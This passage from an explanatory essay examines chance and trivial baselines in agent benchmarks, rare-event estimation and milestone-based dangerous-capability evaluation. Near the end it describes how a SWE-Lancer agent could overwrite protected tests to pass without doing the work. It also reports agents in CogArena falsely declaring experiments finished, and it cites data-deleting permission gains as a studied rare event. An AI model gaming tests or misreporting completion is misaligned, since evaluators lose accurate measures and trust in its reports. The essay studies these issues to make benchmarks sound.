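| Agent57 | 9,352 | 6.7 | 2.0 |
| Human expert | 34,900 | 6.7 | 7.3 |
| Salimans and Chen's agent | 74,500 | 6.7 | 15.7 |
| Human world record | 1,219,200 | 6.7 | 256.5 |

Rank only separates DQN from the rest and can't distinguish agents at the bottom. Badia and colleagues report that MuZero, which beats the average human in 51 of 57 Atari games, also scores 0 here.

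The normalised score separates the players, but when random play scores 0, it is the agent's score divided by the human's, so it depends on which human the tester chooses. With the record holder as the reference, Agent57's score falls from 2.0 to 0.008. The score also depends on the playing conditions. Salimans and Chen's agent averaged only 10,000 points when the game repeated the agent's previous action a quarter of the time, which lowers its normalised score from 15.7 to 2.1.

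In Pitfall, another game with rare rewards, an agent can score 0 without collecting any treasure and still beat typical random play, which loses points and averages −229. An average human scores 6,464, so MuZero's score of 0 gives it a normalised score of 0.03. DQN scores −286, which is worse than the random average.

The starting point also changes the random baseline. *Playing Atari Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Human Checkpoint Replay* (2016) started random players of Montezuma's Revenge from positions that a human had reached, and they averaged 177 points instead of 0.

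Salimans and Chen made learning easier by changing where the agent starts. Their example is a cliff walk in which each step has one right action, and a wrong action sends the walker back to the start. With 50 steps, random play finishes about once in 2^50 attempts. If a learner instead starts one step from the end, then two steps, and so on, its total learning time grows only with the square of the walk's length. They trained an agent to play Montezuma's Revenge this way, using starting positions from a single demonstration. This made the game learnable without changing a random player's chance of success from the normal start.

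### Multilevel splitting

A tester can often estimate a very small probability without waiting for the rare event. *Multilevel splitting*, which dates from work by Kahn and Harris in 1951, breaks it into a product of larger probabilities. For a task with four stages,

P(stage 4) = P(stage 1) × P(stage 2 | stage 1) × P(stage 3 | stage 2) × P(stage 4 | stage 3)

where the bar means "given that the player has reached".

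Suppose each of these probabilities is 1 in 100. The tester runs 1,000 random players from the start, and about ten reach stage 1. The tester saves the game at those points and starts each of 1,000 new runs from a randomly chosen save. About ten of these reach stage 2, and the tester repeats this twice more. After 4,000 runs, the product of the four success fractions is about 10^−8, or 26.6 bits. The typical error is around two-thirds of the value, or about one bit. To get the same precision by playing the whole task from the start, the tester would need more than 200 million runs.

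This also breaks the tie between agents that stop at different stages, because each stage adds its own 6.6 bits.

The stages have to be close enough together for random players to get from one to the next. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (2018) states this condition when applying the method to neural networks. In the task with ten milestones, even the first is too far from the start, so the tester would need smaller signs of progress, such as the five steps on the way to the key in Montezuma's Revenge.

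The tester must also carry the right information from one stage to the next. If the player chooses each move independently at random, saving the game position is enough. A randomly drawn neural network keeps the same weights for the whole game, and one that passes the first stage may be unusually likely to pass the second, so the tester must save the weights too. Drawing a new network at every stage would measure a different random strategy. But if the game has no randomness, copies of the same network will all do the same thing, so the tester has to change the weights slightly and keep only those changes that still reach the current stage.

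*Adaptive multilevel splitting* uses this approach and chooses the levels as it goes. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) describes the steps. The tester scores a population of random samples, sets a threshold that some of them pass, and discards the rest. The tester then copies the survivors and randomly alters them without letting any fall below the threshold. These steps are repeated with higher thresholds until the threshold reaches the target, and the tester multiplies together the fractions that survived each round.

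Parulekar and Liu used the method to estimate the probability that a small language model would produce a particular token on a random input, for probabilities between 10^−9 and 10^−5. Methods that searched for suitable inputs often found none and estimated the probability as exactly zero. Parulekar and Liu avoided this by splitting on the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally. But they had to sample from an approximation of how activations normally vary, and any error in the approximation carries over to the estimate.

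Splitting fails when nothing measures progress. *Multilevel branching splitting algorithm for estimating rare event probabilities* (2016) says the technique needs identifiable intermediate states that lead to the rare event. The silent lock has none, because every wrong setting looks the same. Even when such states exist, a poor choice of levels can waste most of the runs. *A Taxonomy of Distance Metrics for Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (2026) notes that efficiency depends strongly on this choice.

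The ideal measure of progress would be the probability of eventually succeeding from the current position. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* that this is circular, because at the start of the task it equals the probability the tester wants to find. Calculating it means summing over all possible continuations. GPT-2 Small, a language model with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, has about 10^47 possible continuations of ten tokens.

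### Importance sampling

*Importance sampling* replaces the random strategy with one that succeeds more often, then corrects the estimate for the change. Suppose a maze has 20 forks, and a walker reaches the prize only by turning left every time. A walker that chooses left or right by tossing a fair coin succeeds with probability 2^−20, or about one in a million. A walker that turns left nine times out of ten succeeds 12 per cent of the time. The tester counts each of the second walker's successes as (0.5/0.9)^20 of a success, or about 0.0000078, because the coin-tosser would take that route less often. Multiplying the second walker's success rate by this weight gives 2^−20, and 1,000 walks are enough to estimate it to within about 9 per cent.

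Now suppose that turning right every time also leads to a prize. The true probability doubles, but the left-leaning walker takes the new route only once in 10^20 walks. The tester will get the same estimate as before, now half the true value. Every success will still have the same weight, so the tester can't detect the mistake from the data. With many missed routes, the estimate could be wrong by any amount.

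Weights also become unstable over long sequences because they multiply at every step. If the replacement strategy makes each action in a sequence 5 per cent too unlikely, the weight of a 200-step sequence grows about 28,500-fold, and a single such success can dominate the estimate. In *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (2022), Corso, Kim and colleagues say they developed new versions of the method because it scales poorly to long sequences of decisions.

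Yang and colleagues train a modified copy of a language model to produce a rare event more often. They guide the training with a substitute signal because the event almost never occurs at first. For example, if the event is that an agent gains extra permissions and deletes important data, the signal could be how likely the model is to issue a delete command. They penalize the copy for concentrating on a few routes to the event.

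Yang and colleagues tested the method on more than 300 events with probabilities as low as 10^−9. In one group of events, with probabilities from 10^−7 to 10^−9, it was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even counting training. After training on GPT-2, 128 samples gave estimates that were usually within a factor of about 16 (4 bits) of the true value. This is precise enough to distinguish 13 bits from 30, but not 28 from 30. They warn that the observed weights aren't proof that the copy has found every important route.

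A tester who has a successful agent could use it as the replacement strategy. In practice, the estimate will include only the routes the agent tends to take, so it will usually put the tail probability too low and the number of bits too high.

### Milestones from prepared states

The same multiplication can estimate an AI agent's own small chance of success. Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind used it in 2024 for dangerous tasks that their models almost never completed. They divided each task into milestones and ran the model ten times from a prepared state at the start of each milestone.

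In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) re-examine one of these results. On a task with four milestones, two Gemini 1.0 models failed all ten attempts at every milestone. Phuong and colleagues reported a 97.5 per cent probability that the chance of completing the whole task was below 1 in 2,700. To reach the same bound from attempts at the whole task, they would have needed nearly 10,000 failures in a row, instead of 40 failures on the shorter milestones.

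That bound applies to one attempt at the task, but a deployed agent may try many times. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculate how many tries at single milestones the agent could make and still have, with 97.5 per cent confidence, at most a 1 per cent chance of finishing. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, the limit is 169 tries, or 185 with a computer-assisted proof. If the agent keeps each milestone it has passed, the limit is 10, because it needs four successes in total rather than four in a row. A random player has the same advantage in a game that saves progress, so the tester should state whether the baseline may use saved games.

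These calculations assume that passing one milestone doesn't change the chance of passing the next. Suppose an agent happens on a good approach in one attempt out of ten and then passes every milestone, but otherwise fails them all. Tested separately, two milestones would each have a 10 per cent success rate. Multiplying those rates gives a 1 per cent chance of completing both, but the true chance is 10 per cent.

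The prepared states may also be easier or harder to work from than the states an agent would reach by itself. And the agent may not need the milestones. If a program has several bugs, an agent can fix them in any order, but a tester who requires one order will miss the other ways to succeed. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues cite a finding by Højmark and colleagues (2024) that milestone estimates can understate the true success rate, which would make an agent look safer than it is when the task is dangerous.

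### A ladder of baselines

Splitting and importance sampling let us estimate the probability that random play reaches a good outcome with less computation, but they don't change what that probability measures. If it mainly reflects the length of the answer, a better estimate will too.

Stronger baselines can help with both problems. A language model weaker than the agent already writes valid code and spells keywords correctly, so a wordy programming language barely lowers its chance of success. It may also succeed often enough for the tester to measure its success rate. If one such model is too weak or too strong, the tester can use several players of increasing strength and report how often each matches the agent. The most useful players are those that match the agent sometimes but not always.

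For Montezuma's Revenge, an average human, an expert and the record holder could form a ladder of reference scores, but the gaps between them are large. Programs at different stages of training could fill some of these gaps. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) reports that a program called MEME averaged 2,863 points after 200 million frames of play and 12,437 after a billion. Agent57 averaged 200 points after a billion frames and 8,666 after 90 billion. An agent that scores 5,000 would rank between MEME at 200 million frames and Agent57 at 90 billion, whereas a comparison with random play would show only that it scored above zero.

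Adding the bits from different steps of the ladder doesn't give a score against random play. Suppose a script always collects the key and then stops at a locked door, while the agent goes through the door. Random play gets the key once in 1,000 games and then gets through the door one time in ten, so it matches the agent once in 10,000 games. The script never matches the agent, so adding the steps would make the agent look infinitely better than random play. Splitting avoids this mistake because the same kind of random player continues from each stage.

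A world record is a single score, so it can show only whether an agent is above or below it. If an agent always beats the strongest player on the ladder, the results can't distinguish it from a slightly better agent, which is the same problem as with random play. The tester then needs a stronger player, and for the most capable agents there may be none.

### When success is common

Random play also stops being a useful baseline when it nearly always succeeds. If it completes 90 per cent of tasks, a perfect agent scores only 0.15 bits per task. On a test of 20 tasks, random play completes every task 12 per cent of the time, so even a perfect score isn't significant at the 5 per cent level. It completes at least 19 tasks 39 per cent of the time, so an agent that completes 19 has a tail probability of 0.39. CartPole is a milder case, since more than 3 per cent of random networks solve it.

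Adding tasks helps here, unlike in the silent lock. A perfect agent would stand out from random play after 29 tasks, and an agent with a true success rate of 95 per cent would probably stand out after about 180. But making the scoring stricter usually takes less effort. If every competent agent finishes the task, the tester can count each agent's moves, provided that using fewer moves is part of doing the task well.

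## How current agent benchmarks use random play

Designers of recent agent benchmarks use random play mostly to check whether an agent could pass by luck. They seldom rank agents by the probability that random play would do as well, and instead report results in units such as tasks completed or actions used. They therefore need to know that random play almost always fails, but not whether it would succeed once in a million attempts or once in a trillion.

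### Screening out lucky wins

ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of 135 small puzzle games released in March 2026. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) explains how the foundation built and tested them. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and, depending on the game, can press one of up to five keys, undo the last action or click on a cell. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. Each game has several levels, and the first is a deliberately easy tutorial.

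The foundation runs random players on every game before accepting it. In the first check, the players take up to 50,000 steps and must not beat any level. In the second, they take 1,000,000 steps and must not beat any level after the tutorial. A third run, also of 1,000,000 steps, tests all the levels for software faults such as crashes, which random players are good at triggering because they try odd sequences of actions.

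A step is a single action, and one attempt at a level can take many. If an attempt lasts 100 steps, a million steps amount to 10,000 attempts. If all of them fail, the 95 per cent upper bound on the chance of winning is about 3 in 10,000. The foundation sets a stricter limit for random players of one win per 10,000 attempts at a level. A million steps without a win can show that a level meets this limit only if attempts last about 33 steps or fewer.

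The foundation therefore also uses a program that maps each level. The program tries every available action from the opening position, records where each one leads, and repeats this from every new position. When two routes reach the same position, the program merges them. The result is a graph in which points are positions and arrows are actions.

A random player's chance of winning from any position is the average of its chances after each available action. Given the whole graph, a computer can solve for the exact chance of winning from the start. If the graph is too large to complete, a tester can bound that chance by treating every unexplored position first as lost and then as won. Suppose a tester has explored only the left half of the maze and found that one of its four exits wins. The chance of winning is then at least 1/8, if every exit on the right loses, and at most 5/8, if they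 all win.

According to the graph, a random player's chance of beating the first level of one public game in a single attempt is exactly 1 in 355, or 8.5 bits. That is about 28 times the limit, but the foundation accepts it because it expects random players to succeed occasionally on tutorial levels like this one. It is less clear how the level passes the 50,000-step check, which applies to tutorials too. If attempts lasted less than about 200 steps, a random player would more likely than not beat the level during the check.

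The limit of 1 in 10,000 makes lucky wins rare but is a poor measure of difficulty. On a level with four keys where any wrong press ends the attempt, a winning sequence of seven presses is enough to meet the limit. On a level that takes two clicks, each on a particular cell of the grid, random play would succeed about once in 17 million attempts, even if the cells were so conspicuous that most people would click them immediately. The foundation measures difficulty separately by having ten members of the public try each game, and keeps a game only if at least two of them complete every level.

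### Scoring by actions

Random play can't provide a useful scale for these games. Every level after the tutorial is worth at least 13.3 bits to any agent that completes it, however clumsily. The foundation wanted to reward agents that learn a game quickly and to penalise those that try everything, so it counts actions and compares them with a person's. If a typical successful first-time player needs h actions to complete a level and the agent needs a, the agent's score for the level is

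(h/a)²

Suppose the person needs 10 actions. An agent that needs 20 scores 25 per cent, and one that needs 50 scores 4 per cent. An agent that needs 100 would score 1 per cent, but official runs stop at five times the human count, so it scores zero. Without squaring, the agent that needed 20 actions would score 50 per cent, which the foundation considers too generous. Only actions that affect the game count, so thinking does not lower the score.

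The ratio h/a resembles Chis-Ciure and Levin's search efficiency, except that the baseline is a person rather than a blind searcher. Exhaustive search scores poorly on both measures. It had done well in a 2025 preview competition, where the top two entries scored 12.58 and 6.71 per cent by trying as many actions as possible in search of a winning combination.

An agent can get some credit for beating the human count. The paper gives the maximum for a level as 115 per cent, but its formula caps the ratio at 1.15 before squaring it, which would allow 132 per cent. Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the first level has a weight of 1/15 and the last 5/15, so an agent that completes only the first two levels, both at the human pace, scores 20 per cent. A further cap stops unusually fast play on a few levels from making up for unfinished ones.

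The first level carries little weight, so winning it by luck adds little to an agent's score. If every game's first level were as easy to win by chance as the 1-in-355 level, a random agent with one attempt at each game would average at most about 0.02 per cent. The best-known early results were not much higher. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported in March 2026 that Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.37 per cent, GPT 5.4 0.26, Opus 4.6 0.25 and Grok-4.20 0.00.

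Those figures used the second-best human player as the reference. By April the foundation had switched to roughly the median successful player, and its table listed Opus 4.6 at 0.50 per cent, Gemini at 0.40, GPT 5.4 at 0.20 and Grok at 0.10. Opus had moved from third place to first. The new reference probably doesn't fully explain the change, because GPT 5.4's score fell even though the standard had become easier. Differences this small are weak evidence of which model was better.

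The scores rose quickly. In September 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the standard harness, the program that connects a model to the game and lets it carry its own notes forward. With a second harness, which also preserved the model's hidden reasoning between turns and compressed long histories, Astra scored 99.9 per cent. In one run with the second harness, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and an average of 51.7 per cent fewer per level.

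By late November, ARC Prize listed GPT-6.2 at 100.00 per cent, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09 and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, notes that GPT-6.2 Astra's perfect score also relied on a special harness. The total is capped at 100 per cent, so it no longer separates the best models well, although their action counts still could. It still separates weaker models, such as Claude Sonnet 5.5 (72.44 per cent), Gemini 3.8 Flash (35.00) and Inkling 2 Small (2.55).

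### A random agent that scores 31 out of 100

Random play has a different role in *CogArena* (Fernandez, Zhou and colleagues, October 2026), a benchmark in which AI agents take ten psychology experiments in a web browser, as human volunteers do. In one experiment, the participant judges which way a cloud of dots is moving, and in another, decides whether to keep harvesting a patch or travel to a new one.

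Each session receives a score from 0 to 100. Completing the experiment counts for 15 points and accuracy relative to human participants for 35. The other 50 points are for *signatures*, patterns that people reliably show, such as staying longer in a patch when reaching another takes more time or effort. Two experiments have no accuracy score, so their 35 points are split between completion and signatures in proportion to the usual weights.

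To find the score expected by chance, Fernandez and colleagues wrote a program that presses a random valid key on every trial. They ran it ten times on each of the ten experiments and scored the 100 sessions with the same code they used for the real agents. The program averaged 31.31 points.

More than half of that total, 16.6 points, comes from completion. A program that keeps pressing keys always reaches the end, so it gets full marks there. Accuracy contributes only 4.5 points, mostly from experiments such as repeated cooperation games, where a random player's choices and payoffs are fairly close to a person's. The remaining 10.2 points come from signatures.

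A signature earns full credit if the data show the expected pattern at the 5 per cent significance level, and half credit if they lean in the expected direction without reaching significance. Fernandez and colleagues attribute the random agent's signature score to tests that come out significant by luck. But they counted only 15 such results in the 384 tests they could run on its data, about 4 per cent, which is close to what a 5 per cent threshold should produce. Most of the rest of the score comes from half credit, because random data lean in the expected direction about half the time.

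The floor changes how the models' scores look:

| Agent | All sessions | Sessions with enough data | Number with enough data |
|---|---|---|---|
| gemini-3-flash-preview | 58.6 | 58.7 | 96 of 100 |
| kimi-k2.5 | 44.2 | 50.7 | 76 of 100 |
| gpt-5.4-nano | 36.1 | 45.7 | 63 of 100 |
| Random key-presser | 31.3 | 31.3 | 100 of 100 |
| qwen3-vl-235b-instruct | 26.4 | 48.3 | 41 of 100 |

A score of 36 out of 100 is less than 5 points above random key-pressing, so it shows less competence than it appears to. The Qwen model scored below the random baseline because it seldom got far enough to produce usable data. Across the four models, 233 of the 400 sessions failed at least one completion check, and in 191 of those the agent had announced that it was finished before the experiment was over. No model matched the random agent on completion, so Fernandez and colleagues conclude that finishing an experiment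 is not by itself evidence of ability.

In the foraging experiment, all four models scored between 24.9 and 30.2, below the floor of 32.6, even in the sessions with enough data. They chose to stay in a patch 96 per cent of the time, and so earned less than a player who left at random. A stronger model, gpt-5.6-sol, scored 77.7 on the same experiment and beat the floor on all ten experiments, though it took each only once. The low scores therefore don't seem to reflect a limit of AI models in general.

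### Rules that random play exposed

Fernandez and colleagues also changed their scoring because of the random agent. In the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players choose whether to cooperate, an early version of the benchmark gave credit to any agent that cooperated at least sometimes, which a random player almost always does. The revised rule requires an agent to cooperate more than half the time after its opponent has cooperated.

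Fernandez and colleagues changed three scoring rules in an experiment in which participants combine elements, such as fire and water, to discover new ones. They dropped the rule that gave agents credit for preferring elements that lead to many further discoveries. Random players seemed to show the same preference because of how often the basic elements came up. For the other two rules, which reward successful combinations and trying new pairs, they raised the thresholds above the best results from random play. The random agent's signature score on this experiment is now zero, but that floor is only approximate because the random agent makes 80 attempts and the models can make up to 200.

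After these changes, the random agent passes each signature in fewer than half of its sessions, but other simple strategies can still pass at least half the time. The opponent in the prisoner's dilemma copies the player's previous move, so a program that always cooperates would pass the revised rule every time. The models passed in all 12 sessions where the rule could apply, apparently by always cooperating, since the opponent's behaviour never varied enough to show whether they would respond to a defection. Constant cooperation is close to the best strategy against this opponent, so the models deserve credit for passing, but the result doesn't distinguish a model that understands the game from a program that always cooperates.

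### Partial credit in games and web tasks

The chance floor matters most when a benchmark gives credit for incomplete work. *GameWorld* (Ouyang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 170 tasks in 34 browser games, including 2048, Minesweeper and Pac-Man. It reports a success rate and a progress score between 0 and 1 that measures how far the agent got. The researchers conclude that current agents make meaningful partial progress but rarely complete tasks reliably.

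Random key presses would almost never clear a Minesweeper board, so even a low success rate there is informative. But in 2048, where the player slides numbered tiles together, nearly any series of moves will merge some of them, so the same progress score could be well above random play in one game and no better than random in another. Fernandez and colleagues list a novice human player as GameWorld's reference, which gives readers an upper marker but no lower one.

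*Tur[k]ingBench* (Xu, Kordi and colleagues, 2024), an older benchmark, used chance as its main point of comparison. It had models fill in web pages originally written for paid human annotators. GPT-4 did significantly better than random chance but far worse than the estimated upper limit. The overall score averages several kinds of answer, so the random baseline depends on the mix. A random choice between two buttons is right half the time, whereas random text in a text box scores close to zero. Adding more two-button questions will therefore raise every agent's score, including the random one's.

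Some game benchmarks still measure agents directly against random play by using a random player as the opponent. In the chess and hexfolk experiments, for instance, games against random players showed that many models were failing at the format or ending their turns early. A table of wins against strong opponents would have hidden this.

### Agents that do nothing

Constant choices did worse than random ones in the foraging experiment, but the simplest constant choice, an empty response, does well on τ-bench, a well-known test of customer-service agents. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports that an agent that returns only empty responses passes 38 per cent of the airline tasks, more than the 35 per cent resolved by an agent built on GPT-4o.

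Doing nothing earns 38 per cent on the airline tasks because that share of them is deliberately impossible. For example, a customer may ask to change a ticket that the airline's rules don't allow anyone to change. The right response is to refuse, and the scoring code checks for this by testing whether the airline's database is unchanged at the end. An agent that never did anything therefore passes, just like one that read the rules and refused. In the retail half of the benchmark, only 6 per cent of the tasks are impossible, so doing nothing earns only 6 per cent.

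A random baseline could easily fail to reveal this flaw. Suppose a random agent takes 20 actions per task, and each has a 1 in 10 chance of changing the database. It will leave the database unchanged in about 12 per cent of attempts, and so pass about 12 per cent of the impossible tasks. If it never completes a possible task, its total score is about 5 per cent. An agent that scored 30 per cent would then look six times as good as random play, even though it would have scored higher by doing nothing.

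Some published scores are lower than the do-nothing agent's 38 per cent. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) gives scores for 14 models on 50 τ-bench airline tasks. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 54 per cent, but at least seven models, including GPT-5 at its medium setting, scored between 10 and 30 per cent. The do-nothing score comes from a different paper, so small differences in the set-up could matter, but most of these models scored well below it.

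Those seven models may still have been useful. In a set of 50 tasks where 38 per cent are impossible, 19 are impossible and 31 are possible. An agent that completed 15 of the 31 but wrongly gave in to every impossible request would score 30 per cent. It would be far more useful to most customers than a silent agent, but more dangerous to the airline. Reporting the two kinds of task separately would show this difference, because the silent agent would score 100 per cent on the impossible tasks and zero on the possible ones.

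A benchmark that reports a chance floor should therefore also report the score of an agent that does nothing. Running this agent takes almost no compute, and one run is usually enough because its behaviour never varies. This also means it has no spread of scores to rank another agent against, so a tester can simply compare the two agents task by task.

Zhu and colleagues found that other trivial strategies work too. On another 2 per cent of the airline tasks and 3.6 per cent of the retail ones, the scoring code only checks whether the reply contains certain text, so an agent passes if it prints the entire database. On WebArena, a benchmark of website tasks, an empty reply passes the tasks whose correct answer is "N/A". Their checklist for benchmark designers recommends making the correct answer too complex to guess and the correct final state too complex to reach through random or trivial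 changes.

Neither a random agent nor one that does nothing would have exposed a serious flaw in SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid programming jobs. The benchmark kept its tests in a password-protected archive that agents could overwrite without the password. An agent that replaced the tests with one that always passes could score 100 per cent without doing any of the jobs. A random agent would almost never produce the necessary commands, so its score would have stayed near zero and the benchmark would have looked sound.
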